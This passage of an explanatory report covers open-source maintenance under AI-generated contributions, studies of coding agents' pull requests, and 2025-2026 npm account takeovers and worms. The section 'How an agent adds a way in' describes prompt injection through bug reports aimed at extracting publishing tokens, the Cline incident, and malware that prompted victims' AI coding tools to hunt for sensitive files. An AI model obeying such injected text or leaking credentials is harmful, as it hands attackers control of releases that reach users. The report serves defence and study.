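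There is no publicly documented takeover in which AI slop played a part. The OpenJS Foundation and Stenberg give no example, and the best-known takeovers in which an attacker gained a maintainer's trust, event-stream and XZ Utils, began too early to involve AI slop. The argument therefore rests on an analogy with Collin, who was overworked and unwell when he accepted Jia Tan's help.

That analogy is only partly convincing. Jia Tan did useful work for a maintainer who still welcomed strangers, while slop has made many maintainers suspicious of them. The projects that receive the most slop also tend to have teams, whereas a takeover is easiest where one person makes the decisions. But a patient and competent helper must look especially attractive to a maintainer who spends their evenings refuting false reports. Restrictions on outsiders also don't stop an attacker whom a project has already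 admitted. Chiang points out that the malicious releases of XZ Utils, and those in the later Shai-Hulud attacks, came from accounts that people already trusted.

The absence of cases so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low, because this kind of attack takes years. An attacker who approached a tired maintainer in mid-2025 and worked at Jia Tan's pace would not release anything harmful until late 2027.

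Maintainers' exhaustion can also harm users even when there is no attacker. Stenberg says it means less work on the rest of the project and a risk of rejecting a real report. At curl's 2025 rate, a maintainer who read 20 reports could expect at most one to describe a real vulnerability, and would have to give it proper attention after dismissing the others.

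## 2025 and 2026: what studies of agents' code contributions show

Maintainers' complaints about AI slop cover only the submissions they noticed and disliked. To compare agents' code with people's, researchers also need the submissions that projects accepted without complaint. They have had plenty to study since 2025, because many coding agents leave a recognisable mark on the pull requests they open. But most of the main studies use the same collection of popular projects, and none examines thinly maintained libraries separately.

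### How researchers identify agents' code

AIDev is a public dataset of 932,791 pull requests by coding agents. Its compilers looked for signs of agent authorship, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Some agents open pull requests from their own GitHub accounts, some platforms attach a label, and some agents add a note to the commit, such as a line naming Claude as co-author.

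Most studies use a subset of AIDev with fuller records. It contains 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 projects with at least 100 stars, dating from December 2024 to July 2025. OpenAI's Codex opened 65% of them. Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code opened the rest, and Claude Code opened only 459. Half of the pull requests came from just 22 projects, and more than a quarter came from one project, mochi. The median project had two. An average across all these pull requests therefore depends heavily on one product and a few projects. A later version of the dataset runs to March 2026.

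Users can remove most of the marks that agents leave on their contributions. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent or Human?* that Claude Code lets users replace its co-author line with any text and that Cursor lets them turn its line off. Of 6,618 AIDev pull requests labelled as human, 5% contained an agent's name. Nobody knows how many of the others had AI help but show no trace of it. In one case, a stranger sent 8,770 new lines in 95 files to an open-source media player. The maintainer closed the pull request as probably AI-generated. The sender said that AI had only completed lines as they typed, and the record doesn't show who was right.

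Many changes made by agents also never appear as pull requests, because a developer who runs an agent on their own computer can add its work directly to a project. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for several kinds of trace. They found 850,157 Claude Code commits up to late 2025. Searching only for the agent's own account would have found 3.3% of them. Counting only pull requests would miss 79% of the Claude Code adopters found through commits, while counting only commits would miss nearly all Codex users. By December 2024, Cursor had left settings files in 28,909 projects but no commits that the researchers could recognise as its work.

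Horikawa and colleagues tried to recognise agents by style instead. They removed the marks from 7.8 million commits and trained programs to tell agents' commits from people's. Given one commit of each kind, the best program picked out the agent's about 86% of the time. It relied mostly on the size of the change and the length of the commit message, which had a median of 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for people. However, only 5.9% of the commits came from known agents, so even with a fairly low rate of false alarms, at most a third of the commits that a program flagged were really an agent's.

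*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) reports a much better score, 97.2% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. But its program had the easier task of deciding which of five agents had written a pull request already known to come from one of them. A maintainer who receives an unmarked pull request needs to know whether an agent wrote it at all.

### Rules on disclosing AI use

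Maintainers can't reliably tell from style whether a contributor used AI, so they depend on contributors to disclose it. Zorz reports that the Linux kernel project asks contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line to the commit message, naming the tool and the model. The wording credits the tool without calling it an author. In a CNCF survey (2026), more than half of respondents wanted projects to always require disclosure, and another 20% wanted it required in specific cases.

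Projects have not agreed on a common rule for disclosing AI use. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a study of popular projects' AI policies, found that 48.8% of the policies require disclosure and 46.6% give no guidance on it. Some policies ask for a line in the commit message, others for a note in the pull request. One forbids the co-author line that many agents add by default, and asks for a note only when AI wrote a "significant portion" of the submission.

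*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) examines the instruction files that projects write for agents to read before starting work. Among the files with rules for commit messages, 7.4% forbid crediting AI and 3.5% require it. For pull requests, however, nearly 6% require disclosure and about 2% forbid it. A project could reasonably forbid credit in commits to keep its history tidy and still require disclosure in pull requests, but a researcher who searched only its commits would conclude that nobody there used agents.

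Contributors seldom disclose AI use, even where a project asks them to. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) compares eight scientific Python projects, all of which ask for disclosure, with 11 quantum-computing projects, three of which do. In the median Python project, 4.56% of pull requests in 2026 disclosed AI use, compared with 0.43% in the median quantum project. The difference may be due as much to the requests for disclosure as to the amount of AI use. A single person can also distort the figures, as in one project where half of the year's commits disclosed AI use and one maintainer wrote 1,107 of those 1,145 commits.

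A contributor who expects a maintainer to distrust AI-written code has a reason not to disclose using AI. An honest "Assisted-by" line helps the maintainer decide how closely to read a change, but a missing line is no evidence that a person wrote it. Any comparison of "agent" and "human" code therefore compares code that carries a known sign of AI use with code that doesn't.

### Security changes and how projects receive them

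Siddiq and colleagues searched the 33,596 pull requests for security terms, read the 2,598 that matched and kept 1,293 (3.85% of the total) as security-related. Of these, 506 fixed a specific flaw. The rest mostly added security features, such as login checks, or updated settings and dependencies. Projects merged (accepted) 61.5% of the security changes they had decided on, compared with 77.3% of agents' other changes. They merged 54% of the fixes to specific flaws.

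Security changes tend to be larger than other changes, and projects reject large changes more often, whatever the subject. This may help explain why reviewers seem much warier of agents when security is at stake, so Siddiq and colleagues grouped the pull requests by the length of their descriptions.

| Description | Security changes merged | Other changes merged |
|---|---|---|
| Under 36 words | 86.4% of 125 | 84.6% of 10,175 |
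| 36 to 69 words | 86.3% of 153 | 84.1% of 11,220 |
| Over 69 words | 53.4% of 852 | 60.2% of 8,759 |
| All | 61.5% of 1,130 | 77.3% of 30,154 |

Three-quarters of the agents' security changes had long descriptions, compared with 29% of their other changes. If the other changes had the same mix of description lengths, projects would have merged about 66% of them, and the gap in merge rates would shrink from 15.8 percentage points to less than five. That is close to the 4.3-point gap for human contributors in the same projects, who had 79.2% of their security changes and 83.5% of their other changes merged. However, the human figures are not adjusted for description length, which is only a rough guide to the size of a change. Length also partly reflects which agent wrote the change, since the median security description had 42 words for Codex and 421 for Claude Code.

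Agents' security changes took a median of 3.9 hours to close, compared with about seven minutes for their other changes. They also drew an average of 2.5 review comments, compared with 1.0 for the others. Reviewers probably examined the security changes more closely, though larger changes also take longer to read. Human security changes took a median of seven hours, but part of that may have been time spent waiting for someone to start reviewing.

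A median of seven minutes is too short for many maintainers to have studied a stranger's code. For Codex's non-security changes, the median was little more than one minute. Developers start Codex themselves, so the person who merged the change had often probably just asked for it. A high merge rate then shows mainly that people accepted changes they had requested, and is weak evidence of how a maintainer would judge an unsolicited patch. Copilot's security changes had the lowest merge rate, just under 50%, even though 81% of them addressed an issue the project had already recorded.

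Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, checked whether such changes introduce weaknesses of their own. They started from the same 33,596 pull requests but used different search terms and had a language model check the matches, which left 675. Projects had merged 52.4% of these. Excluding pull requests that were still open, the rate is 62%, almost the same as Siddiq and colleagues found.

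Rabbi and colleagues ran Semgrep, a tool that searches code for risky patterns without running it, on each project before and after the change. In 104 of the 675 pull requests (15.4%), the new version set off at least one alert that the old one had not. There were 853 new alerts in all:

- 306 concerned text-search patterns that certain inputs can make extremely slow.
- 110 concerned commands to the operating system that outside input might alter.
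- 87 concerned file paths that might lead outside the intended folder.
- 48 concerned passwords or keys written into the code.

The remaining alerts covered many other types. One pull request accounted for 109 of the 853 alerts, so the number of affected pull requests is a better guide than the number of alerts. The project rejected that pull request, but Rabbi and colleagues report that projects merged many of the flawed ones. Projects often rejected changes for reasons other than the flaws, such as missing tests or an unresponsive submitter, and in those cases they avoided any flaw by luck.

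### Bugs, smells and reversals

Rabbi and colleagues scanned only agents' changes, so their 15.4% does not show whether people would have done better. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) compared agents with people directly in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*. They collected closed pull requests from 489 Python projects up to November 2025, including 9,428 by agents, and sampled 2,275 merged changes by agents and 2,275 by people. Agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as people's or less often, and most of the differences were too small to rule out chance.

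This is reassuring, but it does not prove that the two groups are equal. If 10% of people's changes introduced a bug, samples of this size would be too small to reliably distinguish a rate of 11% for agents from one of 10%. The comparison also covers only merged changes, so it leaves out bugs that reviewers caught before merging. The projects had merged 90% of the pull requests from Codex and 38% of those from Devin, so maintainers had already screened Devin's work far more heavily than Codex's.

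*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) is the largest comparison of security patterns. It starts from 37,623 pull requests, made up of the same 33,596 by agents and 4,027 by people in 810 of the same projects. Kraishan searched the added lines for "security smells", text patterns that often accompany one of eight kinds of weakness. The search covered only the 8,933 pull requests with suitable changes in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, of which 1,225 were by people.

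Kraishan found at least one smell in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones, an odds ratio of 0.63, where 1 would mean no difference. The odds are the number of pull requests with a smell divided by the number without. Out of 1,000 human pull requests, 46 would contain a smell and 954 would not, so the odds are about 0.048. For agents, they are 29 to 971, or about 0.030. Dividing the agents' odds by the human odds gives 0.62, which differs slightly from Kraishan's figure because of rounding.

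Agents had 17 fewer pull requests with a smell per thousand than people did. The uncertainty range for the ratio is 0.47 to 0.85, or 22 to 39 agent pull requests per thousand, against 46 for people. Most of the difference came from two patterns. Agents were less likely to write passwords or keys into the code and to use functions that run text as code. Kraishan found no reliable difference for the other six patterns.

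The agents differed more from each other than the group differed from people. Smells appeared in 1.6% of Cursor's pull requests and 9.5% of Claude Code's. The second figure is based on only 241 pull requests, and Claude Code's median change was nearly ten times as long as the human median, so smells had more chances to appear. Per line, every agent's rate was close to the human rate.

Kraishan also checked which merged changes projects reversed within 90 days. Projects reversed 11.5% of people's changes, 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of Devin's, and the rates for the other three agents were close to the human rate. Kraishan identified reversals by searching for commit messages that announced them, so the figures omit cases where a maintainer rewrote the code without saying so.

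### Why the results differ

Rabbi and colleagues found new Semgrep alerts in 15.4% of agents' pull requests, about five times the 2.9% in which Kraishan found smells, although both studies started from the same set of pull requests. Rabbi and colleagues looked only at security changes, which are larger and more often touch sensitive code. Semgrep also checks for many more patterns, in more languages, than Kraishan did. More than a third of its alerts concerned slow text searches, which were not among Kraishan's eight kinds of weakness.

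Neither figure is a count of vulnerabilities. The patterns can match harmless code, such as a password in a test file, and miss serious flaws. The subtitle library's missing length check would not appear in Kraishan's results, because the study did not cover that kind of mistake or C, the language in which it does the most damage. Small changes to a pattern can also change the results greatly. An early version of Kraishan's search counted ordinary references between files as dangerous file paths, which inflated that category about 150-fold until Kraishan corrected it.

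Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that people mostly give agents repetitive, well-defined work, and that projects merge narrow changes more readily than those that need a wide understanding of the code. If people keep the difficult changes for themselves, their code may contain more bugs than agents' code even when they are better programmers. Comparing changes within the same project does not remove this problem, because a single project can have both easy and difficult tasks.

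Undisclosed AI use also makes the comparison less reliable. If agents had written a fifth of Kraishan's "human" pull requests, and 2.9% of those had smells, as in the disclosed ones, the true human rate would be about 5% and the agents' advantage would be larger than it appears. But people who hide their use of AI may check its work less, in which case the disclosed pull requests would make agents look better than they are.

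Three of the four studies end in July 2025 and the other in November 2025, so they all describe models that companies have since replaced several times. Newer models did better at patching the DARPA flaws, and they may also do better at everyday changes. But developers now give agents longer and harder tasks, so error rates from simple changes in 2025 are a poor guide to error rates on complex changes in late 2026.

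None of the four studies tested whether the security fixes worked. A patch that left the flaw in place would still count as a success in all four if it passed every automatic check and the maintainer merged it, saw no code smells in it and never reverted it.

### The Linux Foundation survey

Repository records don't show how much work agents' contributions cause. The Linux Foundation's *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (2026), published in October, surveyed 234 contributors and maintainers, the people who do that work. Its best-known result, that one in four incoming pull requests is low-quality AI slop, is an estimate by 111 respondents and not a count, as Rudra (2026) points out in *Red Hat Funded a Report*. Zorz describes the category as low-quality or AI-generated changes, which could also include good AI-written code.

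Maintainers of large projects, those with more than 50 contributors, reported the most trouble and put the share of slop at 31%. According to the Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*, 69% of them had seen contributions increase, compared with 59% of all maintainers. Their most common concern was burnout (63%), followed by the quality of contributions (60%), while maintainers of smaller projects worried most about quality. Carter reports in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* that 64% of large projects' maintainers found AI-assisted contributions made reviews longer, whereas people working alone or in small teams often saved time immediately.

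Of the 119 people who answered a question about whether their project had an AI policy, 35% said their project had a formal policy allowing AI use and 10% (about 12 people) said it banned AI contributions. Another 23% said their project planned to write a policy, and 32% had neither a policy nor plans for one. Existing policies mostly ask contributors to disclose AI use and take responsibility for checking their work, but about one contributor in five never mentions AI. About a quarter of projects have no way to verify AI-assisted contributions.

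Three in four maintainers also use AI to help vet contributions, usually to summarise a change or look for errors in its logic. Respondents who use AI estimated that it cuts their review time by more than 40% and their coding time by about half. If both estimates were right, contributors would produce code faster than maintainers could review it, even if both used AI. About one in five said that AI slowed them down on the most complex tasks, which for a maintainer might include judging a security patch.

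Six in ten contributors said they read AI-written code line by line and test it fully before sending it. This seems to conflict with maintainers' estimates of slop, but both could be true if a small number of careless people send most of the bad code. Such people are unlikely to answer a survey about open-source development. The Linux Foundation recruited respondents through its own newsletters and social media and through partners such as Red Hat, which sponsored the study, so independent maintainers with no connection to these organisations may be underrepresented.

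Most maintainers (71%) said AI makes it easier for newcomers to start contributing, but only 13% said it had improved trust in their community, and 53% said it had not. Maintainers who thought newcomers now need more mentoring outnumbered those who thought they need less. An abandoned library that needs a newcomer to revive it might therefore get more candidates but have nobody to mentor them.

### What a study of small libraries would need

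Very little of this evidence concerns thinly maintained libraries. AIDev's curated projects needed 100 stars and at least one pull request from an agent, but a small library used in thousands of products may have neither. None of the four studies groups its results by truck factor or by the number of people who can publish. The survey's categories don't help either, because they count contributors rather than maintainers, so a library with 60 contributors and one maintainer counts as large, while one with 40 active developers counts as small.

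AI World reports that agents' contributions are also growing in repositories that OpenSSF lists as critical, but that list includes Node.js and software from Apple and Microsoft. Choosing important projects is therefore not enough to isolate thinly maintained ones. To sample those, researchers would have to start with libraries that many others depend on and select the ones with one or two active maintainers. Registry records and project histories already contain most of that information. The sample should include libraries written in C.

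Such a study would also need to separate changes by a maintainer's own agent from changes by a stranger's. The maintainer at least reviews a stranger's patch, but the only reviewer of code from the maintainer's own agent may be the person who asked for it. Undisclosed agent use might be easier to handle than in a large project, since one or two people can say which of their changes an agent wrote. They could also record how long each review took, so that researchers could calculate the hours spent per working fix, which merge rates don't measure. Other researchers would then have to test the fixes and record when users received them.

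To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one Kraishan found, researchers would need about 2,000 pull requests from agents and another 2,000 from people. If each library had received two from agents, like the median AIDev project, they would have to recruit about 1,000 libraries. They would also have to follow the code for much longer than 90 days, since the flaw in Log4j went unnoticed for eight years.

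## 2025 and 2026: stolen maintainer accounts and self-spreading malware

Studies of pull requests miss attackers who steal a maintainer's access, which lets them publish a harmful version of a library immediately, without review. The attacker who backdoored XZ Utils spent more than two years earning such access. From August 2025, attackers repeatedly obtained it within days or weeks, and some of their malware used each victim's access to infect more libraries.

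Attackers usually want a token, a string of characters that lets a program log in to a service such as npm or GitHub without a password. Developers keep tokens on their computers, and many projects keep them in their build systems to publish releases automatically. Anyone who copies a token can do whatever its owner could do with it.

### Nx, chalk and debug, and Shai-Hulud

Developers download Nx, a tool for building large JavaScript projects, millions of times a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers published harmful versions of it on npm, using a publishing token they had stolen through a weakness in the Nx project's build system. These versions collected passwords, tokens and cryptocurrency wallets from developers' computers and posted them in public repositories under the victims' GitHub accounts. npm removed the versions within hours and GitHub took down the repositories, but by then other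 people could have copied the data. Attackers later used some of the stolen tokens to make victims' private repositories public.

The Nx malware also looked for AI coding tools on each computer and prompted any it found to search for sensitive files. Ordinary code in the malware took the GitHub and npm tokens, so it did not depend on the AI tools.

On 8 September, Josh Junon, who maintained the small libraries chalk and debug, received an email that seemed to come from npm and asked him to renew his two-factor login. He entered his details on a fake site, and the attackers used them to publish harmful versions of 18 packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week. The added code redirected cryptocurrency payments that people made in a browser.

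Other developers noticed quickly, and the versions were available for only about two hours. In that time they reached roughly one in ten cloud environments, according to the security company Wiz, as cited in AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*. The thieves seem to have made very little money, since most of the servers in those environments never handle a cryptocurrency payment.

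A week later came Shai-Hulud, the first worm (self-spreading malware) to infect large numbers of npm packages. It searched each computer that installed an infected package for tokens. If a token allowed publishing to npm, the worm released infected versions of its owner's other packages, which could then steal tokens from the people who installed them. It infected more than 500 packages before GitHub, which owns npm, removed them and blocked uploads containing the malware. In November, a new version called Shai-Hulud 2.0 infected hundreds more packages, and the stolen data appeared in more than 25,000 public repositories. Microsoft ranked it among the most significant recent attacks of its kind.

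A worm outbreak grows as long as each infected maintainer passes the worm to more than one other on average, and it dies out if the average stays below one. If each maintainer passed it to two others within an hour, a single stolen account would lead to about 1,000 new ones in the tenth hour. Worms can spread easily on npm because installing a typical package means trusting about 40 maintainers, as Zimmermann and colleagues found, and many of those maintainers install one another's packages.

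### Axios: two weeks of preparation, three hours online

Axios is a JavaScript library that programs use to request data over the web. Tafani-Dereeper (2026) reports in *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* that it has more than 100 million downloads a week and that 174,000 packages depend on it. Its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, wrote an account of how attackers got into his computer, and Solar Designer (2026) reproduces much of it in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*.

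About two weeks before 31 March 2026, someone contacted Saayman posing as the founder of a real company. The attackers had copied the founder's likeness and the company's branding. They invited him to a Slack workspace, which had channels sharing the company's LinkedIn posts and what he presumes were fake profiles of its staff and of other open-source maintainers. Then they arranged a Microsoft Teams video meeting in which several people seemed to be taking part. A message said that something on his computer was out of date. Saayman assumed it had to do with Teams and installed the update, which gave the attackers remote control of his computer.

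Willison (2026) explains in *The Axios supply chain attack used individually targeted social engineering* why this works on experienced programmers. He often has to install meeting software at the last moment, and he agrees to everything as fast as he can to avoid being late.

At 00:21 UTC on 31 March, the attackers used Saayman's npm account to publish axios 1.14.1. At about 01:00 they published 0.30.4 for users of the older series. In 1.14.1 they left the library's own code unchanged but added a dependency that installed remote-control malware. They had put that package on npm the previous day. The attackers behind event-stream had also hidden their code in a dependency, but they waited weeks to activate it.

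Outsiders detected the attack at around 01:00 and posted warnings on the project's GitHub page. The attackers used Saayman's account to delete them. Another maintainer, known as DigitalBrainJS, could not lock that account out because it had more rights than their own. DigitalBrainJS told users about the deleted warnings, proposed a change to mark the two versions as unsafe, and contacted npm. npm removed both versions at 03:15, two hours and 54 minutes after the first one appeared.

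On average, axios gets about 1.7 million downloads in that time. The number of harmful downloads must have been lower, because many programs pin an older version. Mistakes in the malware also limited what it could do on Windows and Linux. Even so, several components maintained by Datadog, the monitoring company that published Tafani-Dereeper's analysis, were among those affected.

Microsoft (2026) attributes the attack to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean state group that other companies track under names such as UNC1069. AWS agrees, and attributes the chalk and debug attack to the same group with medium confidence, citing similar methods, reused code and the servers involved. It thinks the motive was money.

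The Hacker News lists several other maintainers whom the attackers approached in the same way as Saayman, including John-David Dalton, who created the widely used library Lodash, and Matteo Collina, who leads the web framework Fastify. Pelle Wessman, who helps maintain the testing tool mocha, accepted an invitation to record a podcast, and during the call the attackers asked him to install an app. When he refused, they asked him to run a command. He refused that too, and they deleted the conversation. An attacker loses little when a two-week approach fails and can try someone else, so a group of people can pursue many maintainers at once even without AI.

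### More worms and stolen accounts

In late April 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP started a new series of worm attacks known as Mini Shai-Hulud. On 11 May, attackers published 84 harmful versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of tools for building websites, in about six minutes, according to Halting Problems' *Mini Shai-Hulud Self-Propagating Software Supply Chain Worm*. *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets* (Mascellino, 2026) reports harmful code in 32 of Red Hat's official packages. Both organisations have many developers, so a large team does not protect a project if one stolen identity is enough to publish.

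The worm that Microsoft named ChainDrop began on 4 August, when attackers took over the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a data-storage library with about 127 million weekly downloads. From that one account, they infected other packages, including flat-cache and file-entry-cache, each with more than 550 million downloads a month. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reported more than 430 infected packages on the second day. The security company Aikido found at least 868, according to CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages*.

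The attackers' first ChainDrop releases went through the projects' normal build systems. Many later releases had no matching change in any public repository because, as Microsoft describes, the worm downloaded existing packages, added itself and published them with stolen npm tokens. A maintainer who watched only their source code would have seen no sign of those later releases.

Attackers may also hold stolen access for a long time before using it. In October 2026, researchers reported that someone had replaced the release files of a tool for managing OVHcloud services with a program that steals secrets. *Hijacked Developer Account Used to Plant Stealer in OVHcloud CLI* (Kovacs, 2026) says the attacker used a developer's GitHub account that an outsider had controlled since March.

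The number of stolen accounts is a poor measure of an attack's damage, because a harmful release may reach few users. On 9 November, attackers used stolen build-system credentials to release a harmful version of bee-js, a library for a data-storage network. It was the latest version for about 75 minutes, but people and automated scanners downloaded it only about ten times, according to an estimate in The Hacker News' *Hackers Compromise Ethersphere's bee-js and Swarm Desktop to Deliver Wallet-Stealing Malware* (2026). A desktop program released in the same attack had 65 downloads.

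The next day, an attacker began using 4,837 stolen GitHub accounts in a campaign called wfx-loot. *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the attacker opened pull requests to test access to 61,764 repositories and ran a program to steal secrets in at least 1,806 of them, or about 3%. Of the pull requests, 10,431 went to repositories that belonged to someone other than the account's owner but that the owner could contribute to. The figures cover only public repositories, and nobody has explained how the attacker got the accounts.

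Zorz (2026) says in *Check your GitHub repos* that at least 50 of the account holders appear to publish packages. Aikido thinks the attacker mainly wanted the secrets in build systems, but those can include publishing tokens that the attacker could use later. Accounts hit by a separate campaign in October were significantly more likely to be hit again, perhaps because some owners had not replaced everything stolen the first time.

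### What is known about the role of AI

The last column of the table gives guesses that the public evidence does not confirm.

| Attack | Documented about AI | Guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Nx, August 2025 | Malware used AI tools on victims' computers to look for files | |
| chalk and debug, September 2025 | Nothing | A model may have written the fake email |
| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | Nothing about how it spread | A model may have written part of the malware, judging by the comments and emojis in one script |
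| axios, March 2026 | Nothing | AI may have imitated the founder or other people in the meeting |
| jscrambler, July 2026 | Malware collected AI coding tools' configuration files | |
| ChainDrop, August 2026 | Malware planted settings files for Claude in victims' repositories | |
| wfx-loot, November 2026 | Malware stole tokens for AI services | AI may have helped to manage thousands of accounts |

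The guess about axios has some support, because Saayman compared the approach to an earlier campaign by the same group against cryptocurrency companies, in which Google had documented that the attackers used AI to deceive victims. But he doesn't say that they used AI on him, and they could have done everything he describes with stolen photographs, a copied logo and a few accomplices. The number of accounts in wfx-loot is also weak evidence of AI use, because an ordinary script can repeat the same steps in thousands of repositories.

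AWS warns that AI models can produce convincing code, documentation and fake maintainers in bulk, but it doesn't link this to the attacks on chalk, debug or axios. In the documented cases, AI tools were mostly targets for theft or misuse on victims' machines. SC Media's *Jscrambler npm package version 8.14.0 contained a malicious infostealer* (2026) lists AI tools' configuration files among the malware's targets, alongside cloud passwords and browser data. These files can contain tokens that let a thief use AI models at the victim's expense.

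This record probably understates attackers' use of AI. Stealing files leaves evidence on a victim's computer, but an email polished by a model looks much like one that a person wrote carefully. AI may therefore have made some of these thefts easier without leaving proof. Attackers did not need it, however, since they were stealing accounts in similar ways before language models could help.

### How an agent adds a way in

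A coding agent that reads text from strangers and also holds credentials can give attackers a new way into a project. A language model receives both its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it does not always reliably separate the two. An attacker could therefore write a bug report that tries to make the agent reveal a publishing token. A person reading the same report might be misled about the bug, but would be unlikely to hand over the token.

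Suppose the owner of the hypothetical subtitle library uses an agent in the build system to sort incoming reports. If the agent can only add labels, a stranger who manipulates it can get some reports mislabelled. If it can also access the token used to publish releases, the stranger may be able to get a harmful version to every user. Splitting the work between separate agents helps only if the agent that reads reports cannot pass instructions or credentials to the agent that publishes releases.

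The coding agent Cline suffered an attack of this kind in February 2026. A researcher had shown that outsiders could manipulate the AI agent that sorted Cline's incoming reports and so reach the project's publishing credentials. Soon afterwards, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline on npm that installed the agent OpenClaw on the computers of people who downloaded it. The researcher said the attacker had used the flaw he found. Cline's developers withdrew the version after about eight hours and replaced the credentials. OpenClaw is not malware, so the harm was small compared with what the attacker could have done with the same access.

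An agent running on a maintainer's computer often has all the maintainer's access, including saved logins and private files. It reads web pages, other people's code and the instructions that come with new packages, any of which a stranger may have written. It may also install packages without asking. AWS describes attackers registering packages under names that AI assistants have invented, in the hope that an agent or a trusting developer will install them.

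Malware already on the computer can use the agent too, as in the Nx attack, but the added danger is limited because such malware can usually read the same files itself. A settings file planted in a shared repository is more worrying. In ChainDrop, Microsoft found files that could restart the malware when another developer used Claude or the code editor Visual Studio Code in the repository, even if that person had never installed an infected package.

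Maintainers can reduce the risk by limiting each agent to the project it is working on, keeping publishing credentials where the agent can't access them, and approving releases themselves. But a maintainer with five hours a week has the most to gain from an agent that handles everything from the first report to the release, and a manipulated agent can do the most damage when it has that much control.

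### Protecting accounts and releases, and what would have helped axios

Two-factor login stops a thief who has only a password, but it did not protect Junon, who also typed his two-factor code into the attackers' site. A passkey, a login credential stored on a device, works only on the genuine website and would probably have stopped that attack. After the September worm, GitHub began limiting how long publishing tokens last, which gives thieves less time to use them but does not stop a worm that uses a token within minutes.

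Stronger login would probably have done little to protect axios. Saayman had two-factor login switched on, but the attackers controlled the computer where he was logged in. The Hacker News quotes Feross Aboukhadijeh, who runs the security company Socket, as saying that neither two-factor login nor safer publishing matters once such malware is running. That is slightly too pessimistic, because if npm had required a touch on a physical key for every release, the attackers would have had to trick Saayman again or find a way around the check. Saayman suspected that they might have used a recovery code, which is designed to bypass such checks.

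Trusted publishing removes the stored, permanent npm token that an attacker could copy. The maintainer tells npm which build system may release the package, and npm accepts a release when GitHub confirms that it came from that system. The package then carries provenance, a signed public record of the repository and build that produced it. An attacker who has only a stolen npm token may be unable to publish.

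Axios already used trusted publishing for its main series, but the older series still relied on a stored token, and npm also accepted releases made directly from Saayman's account. The attackers published from his account. Allowing only trusted publishing would have forced them to go through GitHub and leave a visible change in the repository. That might only have slowed them down, because they also controlled his GitHub account.

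Later attackers did go through the build system. In the GHAPPIER attack of 9 September 2026, someone who could change the code of a small npm package altered its release process and published malware with valid provenance. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the malicious version stayed the latest for under 36 minutes. The security company CloudSEK noted that provenance shows where a package was built but not whether its source code is malicious. *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Socket, 2026) reports that all ten harmful versions of another tool had also carried valid provenance in August.

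Missing provenance can still be a useful warning. The genuine axios 1.14.0 came from the build system and 1.14.1 did not, so a tool that refused any release lacking provenance when the previous release had it would have rejected 1.14.1. It would not have rejected 0.30.4 if the older series had never carried provenance.

Requiring a second person to approve each release would have been a stronger protection, if Saayman's account could not turn the requirement off. Axios had another active maintainer, who spotted the problem and acted within 40 minutes of the first detections. A library with one maintainer can have this protection only if an outsider agrees to approve its releases, perhaps at short notice for a security fix.

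An installation delay would have protected axios's users most reliably. Package managers, the programs that download libraries, can now be set to ignore versions newer than a chosen age. A one-day delay would have blocked both harmful versions of axios and the harmful releases of chalk, debug and bee-js. Microsoft recommends this setting, which requires no work from the maintainer and protects users even when attackers have complete control of the maintainer's computer.

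Waiting to install new releases can also slow a worm. Suppose each infected maintainer would normally infect two others. If 60% of potential victims wait until npm has removed the infected releases, each maintainer infects only 0.8 others on average and the outbreak dies out, which also benefits people who don't wait. Security companies could still find malware if everyone waited, because they scan new packages without waiting for users to install them. Outsiders detected the axios attack within about 40 minutes.

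Waiting works only when someone discovers the attack during the delay. A week would not have been enough for event-stream or XZ Utils, where the malicious code went unrecognised for more than a month. Attackers who know that users wait a day can also write malware that stays inactive for longer. A delay on npm packages does not stop attackers from stealing secrets directly from GitHub repositories, as in wfx-loot.

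Delays also hold back security fixes while attackers study them. A company can exempt urgent fixes, but an attacker could describe a harmful release as an urgent fix. Someone therefore has to check that the flaw and its fix are genuine before skipping the delay. For a thinly maintained library, the only person who can confirm that may be the maintainer whose account was stolen.

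## February to December 2026: real flaws found faster than they are fixed

While thieves were stealing maintainers' accounts, AI models were becoming much better at finding accidental flaws. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Its researchers used the model to find more than 500 vulnerabilities in open-source code already in use, and began checking them and reporting them to maintainers, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic adds AI vulnerability scanning to Claude Code*. Fortune's *Anthropic rolls out AI tool that can hunt software bugs* (2026) reports that some had long gone undetected in software that businesses and critical infrastructure depend on.

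The curl project had just ended its bug bounty because false reports were wearing out its team. By 3 April, its lead developer was saying that the slop had given way to a "plain security report tsunami" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said that many of the reports were really good and that he was spending hours a day on them.

### Accurate reports at curl

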